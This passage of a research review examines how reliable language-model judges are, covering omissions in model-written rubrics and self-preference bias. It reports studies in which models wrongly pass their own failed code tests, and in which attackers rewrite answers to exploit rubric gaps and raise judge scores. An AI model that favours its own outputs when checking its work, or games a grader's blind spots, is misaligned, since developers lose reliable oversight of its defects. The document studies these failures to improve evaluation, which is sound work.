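Medical rubrics have similar omissions. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, write criteria for HealthBench queries and compared them with the physicians' criteria. At one similarity threshold, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no counterpart in the model's rubric. Such figures depend heavily on the threshold. The share of the model's criteria without a physician counterpart was also 56%, but fell to 9% when the required similarity was halved. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) found that results also depend on the definition of a match when a language model does the matching. A combined score for precision and recall fell from about 0.5 to 0.1 when the prompt defined a match more strictly. Recall figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

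In one of Dhole and Agichtein's examples, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric rewards specific advice for heavy bleeding and for a prolapsed umbilical cord, and takes off points for advising manoeuvres she can't perform on herself. The model's ten criteria cover urgent transfer and general danger signs but none of these specifics.

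The model's rubric also assigns negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. A comparison of topics wouldn't reveal this error. Dhole and Agichtein add up the points for all satisfied criteria and divide by the positive total. In this rubric the positive and negative points both come to 17, so a response that satisfied all ten criteria would score zero. Such errors may help explain why physician-written responses averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

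Another approach avoids having to match criteria by comparing the rankings that rubrics produce. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) collected eight models' responses to each of 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research. A single judge scored the responses using an expert rubric and rubrics written by various models. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, agreement with the expert rankings was 0.43 for GPT-5.2's rubrics, 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and 0.28 to 0.37 for those of five other general-purpose models. For only the three responses that scored highest under the expert rubric, GPT-5.2's agreement fell to 0.17. Some drop is expected because three good responses differ less than eight mixed ones, but a developer choosing between two strong models would still get little guidance from these rubrics.

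The evidence that each model has its own standards is weaker. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes model-written rubrics as consistent within a model but fragmented across models, and concludes that developers shouldn't write one rubric and use it with every model. It cites *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote criteria that other models then applied. On dialogue, the judges' scores mostly agreed well, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 under Llama's rubric. On summaries of biomedical papers, the correlations were mostly below 0.3.

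The fragmentation is therefore limited to one of the two tasks, and the rubrics may not be its cause. Even when Siro and colleagues gave the models human-written criteria for the same biomedical summaries, the models' scores correlated poorly with human scores (−0.09 to 0.30). The models also weren't clearly more consistent when using their own criteria. On dialogue, adding examples to the prompt changed a model's scores less under human criteria (correlations of 0.89 to 0.95) than under its own (0.57 to 0.89). All five models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges.

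### Missing where the answer is weak

Recall is an average over all expert criteria, including the many that a good response already meets. But $m$ concerns defects, so it depends on whether the rubric covers the criteria that the response fails.

Skalnes and colleagues measured something close to this on 105 HealthBench queries. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the queries, and three models from other developers, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5, wrote rubrics. GPT-5.6 Terra then edited its answers, changing as little as possible, to satisfy every criterion in a model-written rubric. A Gemini model scored the original and edited answers on the physicians' rubric.

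If the model-written rubric covered the same defects as the physicians' rubric, the edits should have repaired many of them. With Opus 5's rubrics, the net gain was 11% of the physicians' criteria that the original answers had failed, and with the other two writers' it was not distinguishable from zero. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time. When they edited an answer to pass a model-written criterion it had failed, the change had no effect on the physicians' rubric for 82% to 87% of the criteria. When they edited an answer to fail a criterion it had passed, the change had no effect for only 47% to 57%.

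The two kinds of rubric thus overlap mainly on things that GPT-5.6 Terra already does well. Estimates of $m$ based on recall may be misleading, because a rubric that recovers half of the expert criteria may recover far fewer than half of those that matter for a given answer. The overlap also suggests that using a different model family may not fill the gaps, since none of the models that wrote rubrics shared a developer with the generator.

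On a more charitable reading, the criteria that a strong answer fails may be unusual ones that another physician wouldn't have listed. Editing the answers to satisfy the physicians' rubric didn't reliably raise their scores on the model-written rubrics, which fits this reading. The pattern also didn't appear for two of the other response models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20.

Model-written rubrics were much better at detecting when answers got worse. When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote its answers to fail a model-written rubric, the new versions no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met. This is an easy test, because a rewrite that fails every item is bad in obvious ways, but it suggests that developers can use such rubrics to detect when an update has made a product worse. The rubrics are less useful for finding out what is wrong with a product that already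 looks good.

### How a rubric narrows the judge's attention

A judge may notice an unanticipated defect when it has no rubric but may miss the same defect when it has one. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this tendency to overlook features that the rubric doesn't mention *criteria loophole bias*.

Li and colleagues tested for this bias by having an attacking model rewrite responses to creative-writing and role-playing tasks. The model tried to exploit gaps in the rubric, under instructions to preserve each response's meaning. An attack succeeded if the judge's score then rose by 0.5 points for creative writing or 10 points for role-playing. Such a rise means the judge rewarded changes that weren't supposed to improve the substance. They report that the bias is widespread in creative writing.

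They also tested model-written rubrics on 1,056 pairs of responses from 12 kinds of task. On unaltered pairs, the rubrics changed six judges' accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.3 points. When an attacker had rewritten the worse response in each pair with the rubric or a reference answer in view, giving judges that rubric or answer tended to lower their accuracy. Because the attacks were deliberate, they don't show how often ordinary responses happen to have flaws that the rubric misses. They are more relevant to a generator that has seen the rubric or trained against it.

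The evidence on whether an incomplete rubric is better than none is mixed. In RubricBench, every judge did better with its own rubric than without one. But the survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another set of response pairs, from 55.6% to 42.9%. A developer can test whether a rubric helps with little effort, by running the judge with and without it on a few dozen answers with known defects. It also seems sensible to let the judge report serious problems that no criterion covers.

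### Finding the missing criteria

People can write some of the criteria and leave the rest to a model. In RubricBench, the prompting method with the highest recall, 54%, starts from broad criteria chosen by humans. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, its accuracy was only 53.8%, 4 points lower than that of a method with lower recall. It may be better for people to write a few criteria specific to the task, since two such criteria helped Gemini 3 Flash substantially.

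Showing the model example rubrics also helps. Dhole and Agichtein retrieved physician-written rubrics for similar queries and put them in the model's prompt. The share of missed criteria fell from 56% to 41%, and agreement with scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.55. The rubrics also became more repetitive. In the childbirth case, one criterion rewarded advice to transfer the patient and another penalised its absence, so the same point counted twice. The method also needs expert rubrics from the same field, which a developer entering a new field won't have.

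Yang and colleagues look for gaps in a rubric adversarially, on the premise that a defective response with a high score exposes one. The refined rubric catches the error in their example of the response that places Paris in Asia, and it also catches the wrong definition of convergence. This method suits cases where someone can recognise a bad answer but couldn't have predicted it. If the model that wrote the rubric also has to recognise the bad answer, it will miss any false claim that it classifies as true.

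Training can improve the rubrics a model writes. For GenRubric, Chen and colleagues had a model write eight rubrics for the same question, and a second, fixed model wrote a response to satisfy each one. A rubric earned a higher reward if its response also scored well under the other rubrics, on the theory that a narrow rubric leads to a narrow response. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this raised agreement with expert rankings from 0.32 to 0.45, slightly above GPT-5.2. But all eight rubrics come from the same model, so a criterion that appears in none of them can't affect the reward. The method can make the model include its occasional criteria more often, but it can't directly add criteria the model never writes.

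The strongest counter-evidence to RubricBench comes from a newer model. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol the instructions and documents for four legal and business review tasks, each with 58 to 73 expert-written criteria. A single call recovered about 78% of the expert criteria on average. The same model decided what counted as a match, with no human check, so the figure may be too high. The tasks also make criteria easier to write, because many requirements are visible in the documents. For example, one expert criterion is that the summary states the total contract value of $43.2 million, which a careful reader can find in the documents, whereas the savings question does not mention an interest rate.

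Karkehabadi and colleagues then had the model search the documents in several ways, such as going through each contract clause or following each named company across files. This raised recall to about 88%. Each new kind of search added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5. The result is consistent with the failure of extra sampling in RubricBench, and it suggests changing what the model looks at before asking it to try again.

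The wider search produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, far too many for a normal rubric. When Karkehabadi and colleagues kept only the 60 that an automatic ranking placed highest, recall dropped from 88% to 35%, although a selection made using the expert rubric could have kept it at 88%. Their ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others in the pool, so it tended to discard rare ones, and a better ranking could surely recover some of the loss. Pruning the list with a language model made it worse overall than leaving it uncut, because the model threw out useful criteria. Since a model can generate the right criterion and still leave it out of the rubric, a person looking for omissions should read the discarded candidates as well as the final list.

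## Why judges favour their own outputs, and how much of it is bias

A model that rates its own answers highly may be biased towards them, lenient towards all answers, or right that its own are good. Suppose three judges each answer 100 questions, compare their answers with a human expert's, and prefer their own 70 times. They then compare another model's answers with the expert's. Each pair of answers also has a *gold label*, a trusted verdict on which is better, which may come from an answer key or a careful human reader.

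| Judge | Prefers its own answer | Its own answer is better | Prefers the other model's answer | The other model's answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Biased | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The raw win rate is 70% in every row. Subtracting the other model's win rate doesn't separate the accurate judge from the biased judge, because both show a gap of 20 points. Gold labels show that the accurate judge doesn't overrate its own outputs, but the lenient judge and the biased judge both give their own outputs 20 wins too many. A researcher can tell those two apart only by also checking the other model's wins, which the lenient judge overstates by 20 and the biased judge doesn't overstate at all. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turn this check into a ratio.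 They divide the rate at which a judge overrates its own outputs by the average rate at which it overrates outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference, however lenient the judge.

Without gold labels, a researcher can hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much difference this makes. Models from four open-weight families compared answers in 9,312 judgments, and no judge saw its own output, so the study measures preference for a model's family. The average support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ is

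$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ is the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support this judge gives this candidate. The obvious measure of bias, which compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three, equals $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ and so mixes strength with bias. Comparing the four judges' support for the same family gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which contains only the bias. Qwen looked heavily biased (0.160) and Yi looked neutral (−0.004) on the first measure, but both scored 0.076 on the second. The first measure had exaggerated Qwen's bias because Qwen's answers were strong, and hidden Yi's because Yi's answers were weak.

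### Self-recognition

An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It also favoured them more than the difference in quality seemed to justify, since human readers preferred them to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's only 63% of the time.

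To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of telling their own summaries from others'. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length or number of vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels naming each summary's author. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever summary carried their own name, but only on one of the two datasets. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

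Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove causation. The training also made the models more confident in their choices between two summaries, which could have raised both scores.

Later tests gave less support to the idea that models recognise their own outputs. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models had to pick out their own answer to a security question from a set of answers. No model did so consistently. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether outputs were their own. On programming tasks, the judges' self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs they recognised and 0.72 for outputs they didn't. On instruction-following tasks, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, too close to distinguish. Recognition and preference go together in some settings, but either could cause the other, because a judge may claim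 code as its own after rating it highly.

### Familiarity and perplexity

A judge could also favour its own writing without recognising it, if it favours any text that it can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

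A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model's own outputs tend to have low perplexity for that model because it generated them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The difference, 0.52, was the highest among eight models, three of which had negative scores. Most of the models they could test for perplexity favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, and did so about equally whether or not the answer was their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference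 is a preference for familiar text. However, they had no perplexity values for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test this explanation on it.

Later work supports part of this explanation. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, and text from other families about 4. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though the remainder was still statistically significant. Predictability explains only some of what judges prefer. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and perplexity, and the judge still preferred English answers to Chinese ones when perplexity was equal. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at outputs with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on code,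 though it was close to 1 on their other two benchmarks.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the models being judged did not write anything. Ten recent models each chose 20 of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings or styles for a story, then scored their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher.

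But nearly all the judges liked Kimi's selections. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that each gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. The average gap was then 0.003 points, although simply labelling a selection as the judge's own did raise its score. The judges apparently didn't favour the choices they would have made themselves, which counts against a broad version of the familiarity explanation. A narrower version, in which the judge responds to familiar wording, is still possible.

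### When the judge is right

Self-preference is harmless when the judge's own answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this is so, using maths, general-knowledge and programming questions with known answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, better problem-solvers were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the subject. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. For the strongest Qwen and Llama models, the figure was between 81% and 89% on general knowledge and programming.

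Chen, Wei and colleagues then looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer in 86% of these cases in maths and 73% in general knowledge. They call this *harmful self-preference*, and in those two subjects it was more common among stronger models.

The two results are compatible because strong models make few errors. Suppose a model answers 96 out of 100 such questions correctly, and prefers its own answer on all 96 and on 3 of the 4 it got wrong. Then 96 of its 99 self-preferences, or 97%, are justified, but it has also preferred 75% of its own wrong answers. The 75% matters more because the evaluation is meant to find those four errors. That rate is the pairwise counterpart of the false-pass rate $s$.

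### Uncertainty on hard questions

A judge that got a question wrong may be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies mistook this for self-preference. They take a question where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one. They measure self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities.

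They applied this control to the data or methods of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The finding from the news-summary experiment held up least well. On one dataset, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries 49% of the vote and other models' inferior summaries 67%. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior in this rerun, and its judgements may reflect its own preferences.

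The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges backed fewer of their own errors when they did this. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured their own outputs more when they reasoned first.

This is a strong argument against calling judges narcissistic, but a much weaker one for self-review. If a judge backs its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, its self-preference is only 5 points, but half of its own errors still get through. The control also varies the author under a fixed judge, so it doesn't test what happens when a developer separates the roles by giving the same author a different judge. Separating them could remove some of the 89.6%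 as well, if the outside judge doesn't share the generator's errors.

### The gold-judgment method and model size

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use gold labels for tasks that have no answer key. They take a majority vote of three outside models as the gold judgment, and define the DBG score as the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate. In their notation,

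$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own, and $\sigma$ converts a difference in quality into a probability of winning. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, which makes Qwen look slightly biased, but the gold judges gave them 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score is therefore about −2 points, and if anything it was too modest.

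Small models had much higher DBG scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points when it judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored only 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But the small model seems to have voted at random. A random judge gives itself 50% of the wins, so if its answers deserve only 8%, its DBG score is 42. On the same dataset, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers 49.8% of the vote and other models' inferior answers just as much. When they control for how a judge votes on other models' inferior answers, the remaining self-preference rises with size, from about 5 points for the 7-billion version to 9 for the 14-billion version and 12 for the 32-billion version.

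The DBG experiments also suggest that wording contributes to the bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B's base version fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. A weakness of the method is that the gold judges are also language models, and they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 pairs.

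### Judges that disfavour themselves

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 judges on 100 everyday instructions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, first scored every response out of 10. Two responses counted as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each judge compared its own responses with equally good ones, seeing every pair in both orders. Its bias score is the share of pairs in which it chose its own response in both orders, minus the share in which it chose a given response in both orders when neither was its own.

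| Judge | Chose own response | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight judges favoured their own outputs, nine disfavoured them, and three had scores close to zero. One of the three was Llama 3.2 3B, which almost never chose the same response when the order of the two was swapped, so its neutral score isn't evidence that it judges fairly. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 had quite different scores, so a developer can't safely assume that a new version of a judge has the same bias.

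The scores depend on GPT-5 and Gemini having judged quality correctly. Claude's negative score could mean that it undervalues its own responses, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overvalue them. The baseline mainly corrects for how often a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. It doesn't correct for a preference that the judge's own writing happens to match, so a judge that favours detailed answers and also writes them would still count as biased.

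### What survives the controls

The study with the least sign of self-preference is *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each described the same products, research papers and films, and then each chose between a human-written description and a model-written one. Żatuchin adjusted for how attractive each model's text was to all five judges and how much each judge favoured model-written text in general. After this adjustment, a model chose its own text on average only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected ($p = 0.14$). The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points, but it can't rule out one of 3.

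The five models did share a strong preference for model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says that whether models share a taste bears on its business.

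Newer models give a different result on medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, which is hard to explain if the main cause is that judges recognise their own answers.

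The difference between these two studies may come from the tasks. Żatuchin's descriptions all present the same facts about a product, so mainly the writing varies. Medical answers also differ in what they recommend, so a judge with a false belief about a drug may favour its own answer because it reflects that belief. Ansari and colleagues compare the judges only with one another, so their data can't separate such agreement from a preference for the model's own style. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an older experiment in which models chose between a retrieved passage and a model-written one. The own-model effect there was 14.8 points, but a passage a model writes from memory restates what it already believes.

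The results by subject fit this explanation only partly. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removed about 99% of the measured self-preference in maths, 79% in general instruction following, and 68% on questions about common misconceptions. On general knowledge, the share of the vote that Llama 3.3 70B gave to its own wrong answers was still 23 points higher than the share it gave to other models' wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-72B the gap was 19 points, and each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. Qwen also still showed a 20-point bias in maths, but on only 20 questions. On general chat prompts, Awuni and colleagues found that judges from all four model families preferred their own family's outputs by 3 to 8 points.

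Self-preference therefore seems to exist in some current models, particularly on questions where facts are in dispute, but it is usually much smaller than it appears from the raw win rates. For many tasks, a taste that models share may be the larger problem. In the table at the start of this section, the lenient judge prefers any model's answer to the expert's. If the outside judges have the same taste, they too will prefer that judge's answers 70 times out of 100, and a measure that compares judges with one another will show no bias. Replacing the judge with another company's model wouldn't help, because both would pass the same defective outputs.

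There are several signs that model judges favour model-written text. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality, among other qualities, although the stories weren't labelled by author. Human readers didn't share its strong preference for these stories. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judges rarely chose a human-written summary over a model-written one. Judges from Google and Mistral showed a similar preference even when the model-written summaries came from a model with only a billion parameters, so the strength of the model-written text is unlikely to be the whole reason.

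Formatting may be part of why judges favour their own outputs. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges preferred answers formatted with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) 17 to 40 percentage points more often than human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, preferred them about as often as the human readers did. The comparison used only 30 pairs and two annotators, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a developer could run a check of this size in an afternoon before choosing a judge.

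## Self-preference when the judge follows a rubric

Explicit criteria ought to remove most self-preference, because a question such as whether a summary has exactly four sentences leaves the judge little room for taste. Pombal and colleagues tested this with twelve models from five families: Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Each model answered the prompts in three benchmarks, then judged the outputs of all twelve, one yes-or-no criterion at a time.

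On two of the benchmarks, a program determines the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts containing instructions that code can check, such as a ban on commas. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems with hidden unit tests, each of which runs the code on one input and checks the result. Pombal and colleagues turned 5,685 of these tests into criteria, and the judge decided whether the code met each one. No program can check the physician-written criteria in HealthBench, the third benchmark, so the majority vote of five model judges was treated as the correct verdict.

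### The ratio and its limits

With yes-or-no criteria, the self-preference ratio from the previous section becomes a ratio of two false-pass rates:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{own}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Both rates count only criteria that an output really failed. For example, Qwen3 235B broke 65 of the IFEval instructions. As a judge, it wrongly passed 52 of those 65, or 80%. It wrongly passed an average of 61.7% of the failures by unrelated models, so $R = 0.800/0.617$, or 1.30.

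On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B (1.08). GPT-5 had a higher ratio than either, 1.47, but it is based on only 32 instructions that GPT-5 broke. As the judge, GPT-5 passed 7 of them, and at its rate for unrelated models it would have passed about 5.

Very lenient judges can't have a high ratio, but their leniency is a much bigger problem than self-preference. Gemma 3 27B passed 88% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio would be only 1.14 even if it passed every failure of its own. Its overall accuracy was 89%, but a judge would have done as well by marking every instruction as followed, because the twelve models followed about 90% of them.

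### GPT-5's ratio of 20

Self-preference was much clearer on the programming problems, where eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. The table shows six of the twelve.

| Judge | Accuracy | False passes on own code | False passes on unrelated models' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
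| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it also had by far the highest false-pass rate on its own code relative to unrelated models' code. Its code failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly marked 128 of those failures as passes. At its false-pass rate for unrelated models, it would have passed about 6. These 337 verdicts are only about half a percent of GPT-5's verdicts, so they barely affect its 97% accuracy. A developer who chose GPT-5 for its accuracy and then used it to check its own code would get about twenty times the false-pass rate it has on unrelated models' code.

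The ratio is so large mainly because its denominator is small. Llama 4 Scout's ratio is close to 1, yet it passed 79% of its own failed tests, about twice GPT-5's share. A developer who chose Llama 4 Scout over GPT-5 for its lower ratio would let many more defects through. Qwen3 235B has a low ratio and few false passes, but its accuracy is only 65% because it rejected much working code.

The 128 errors that give the ratio of 20 have a modest effect on GPT-5's overall score. GPT-5 failed 5.9% of the tests. If it made no mistakes in judging the tests it had passed, its own verdicts would give a failure rate of 3.7%, a difference of about 2 points.

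More reasoning didn't lower the ratio. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low reasoning effort, while its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56. This needn't mean it became more lenient with itself, because the ratio also rises when a judge improves more at catching other models' failures than at catching its own.

On IFEval, judges showed considerably less self-preference when they applied criteria than when they picked the better of two responses, but direct scoring reduced it about as much. Judging one criterion at a time, the usual way to keep one judgment from influencing the next, led to slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria at once. These comparisons did not include the GPT-5 and Claude judges.

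### Favouritism or harder mistakes

GPT-5 is also a better programmer than most of the other models, so its mistakes may be harder to spot, and there is good evidence that they are. Pombal and colleagues measured the difficulty of each piece of code by how often the twelve judges' verdicts on it were right. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were on code where the judges' average accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

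They then recalculated the ratio among pieces of code of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups they highlight, still very high. GPT-oss-120B's fell from 5.97 to 1.13 and 1.98 in the two hardest of these, neither clearly different from 1. It was higher in some other groups. Difficulty may therefore explain much of GPT-oss-120B's ratio but not GPT-5's.

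Pombal and colleagues' second control, which uses only tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed, is more convincing. As the judge, GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen3 235B's. This also answers much of Roytburg and colleagues' objection to earlier studies, because GPT-5 had failed all these tests itself and so had no general advantage in judging the other model's attempts. The comparisons use 209 and 247 tests, and the intervals are wide (3.1 to 12.8 for Claude). Two programs can also fail the same test for different reasons, one obvious and one subtle.

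The committee experiment suggests how much of the ratio is specific to GPT-5. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, the ratio on GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 has only one of the five votes, so a failed test can pass only if at least two judges from other families also accept it. The remaining 4.18 therefore depends on errors that those judges make too. The five judges also agreed somewhat more than chance would produce on tests that all twelve programs had failed. The correct verdict on those tests is always no, so the extra agreement can only come from shared errors.

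The committee also lowered the ratio for Claude's code, from 1.78 to 1.29, but none of the changes on IFEval was statistically significant. Replacing GPT-5 with a single judge from its own family would help only a little. GPT-oss-120B had a higher ratio on GPT-5's code (8.95) than on its own code, and it marked as passed about 30% of the tests that GPT-5's code had failed.

### Physicians' criteria

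On HealthBench the results vary in direction. GPT-5 passed 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of unrelated models', a ratio of 1.54. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite, passing 17% of its own and 24% of the others', for a ratio of 0.71. Pombal and colleagues recalculated the ratios using only comparison models of similar quality, and separately after removing the judge's own family from the vote that decides the truth:

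| Judge | Original ratio | Similar-quality models only | Own family removed from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.14 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

GPT-5 stays well above 1 and Llama well below it, but three of the other judges are above 1 in some comparisons and below it in others. Whether any of these three appears to favour itself on medical criteria therefore depends on the reference used.

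Pombal and colleagues also calculated how far each judge shifted the models' overall scores, after subtracting the judge's average leniency. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, which is enough to change a ranking, since the five models below it all scored between 57 and 63. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points, the most of any judge.

The larger figure, Gemma 3 4B's, is weaker evidence of self-preference because six other judges, four of them from outside the Gemma family, also gave that model between 3 and 5 extra points. A lenient judge helps weak models most, because they have more failures to overlook, and subtracting the judge's average doesn't remove this effect. The same six judges took 3 to 8 points off GPT-5, so the extra points GPT-5 gave itself go against the general pattern.

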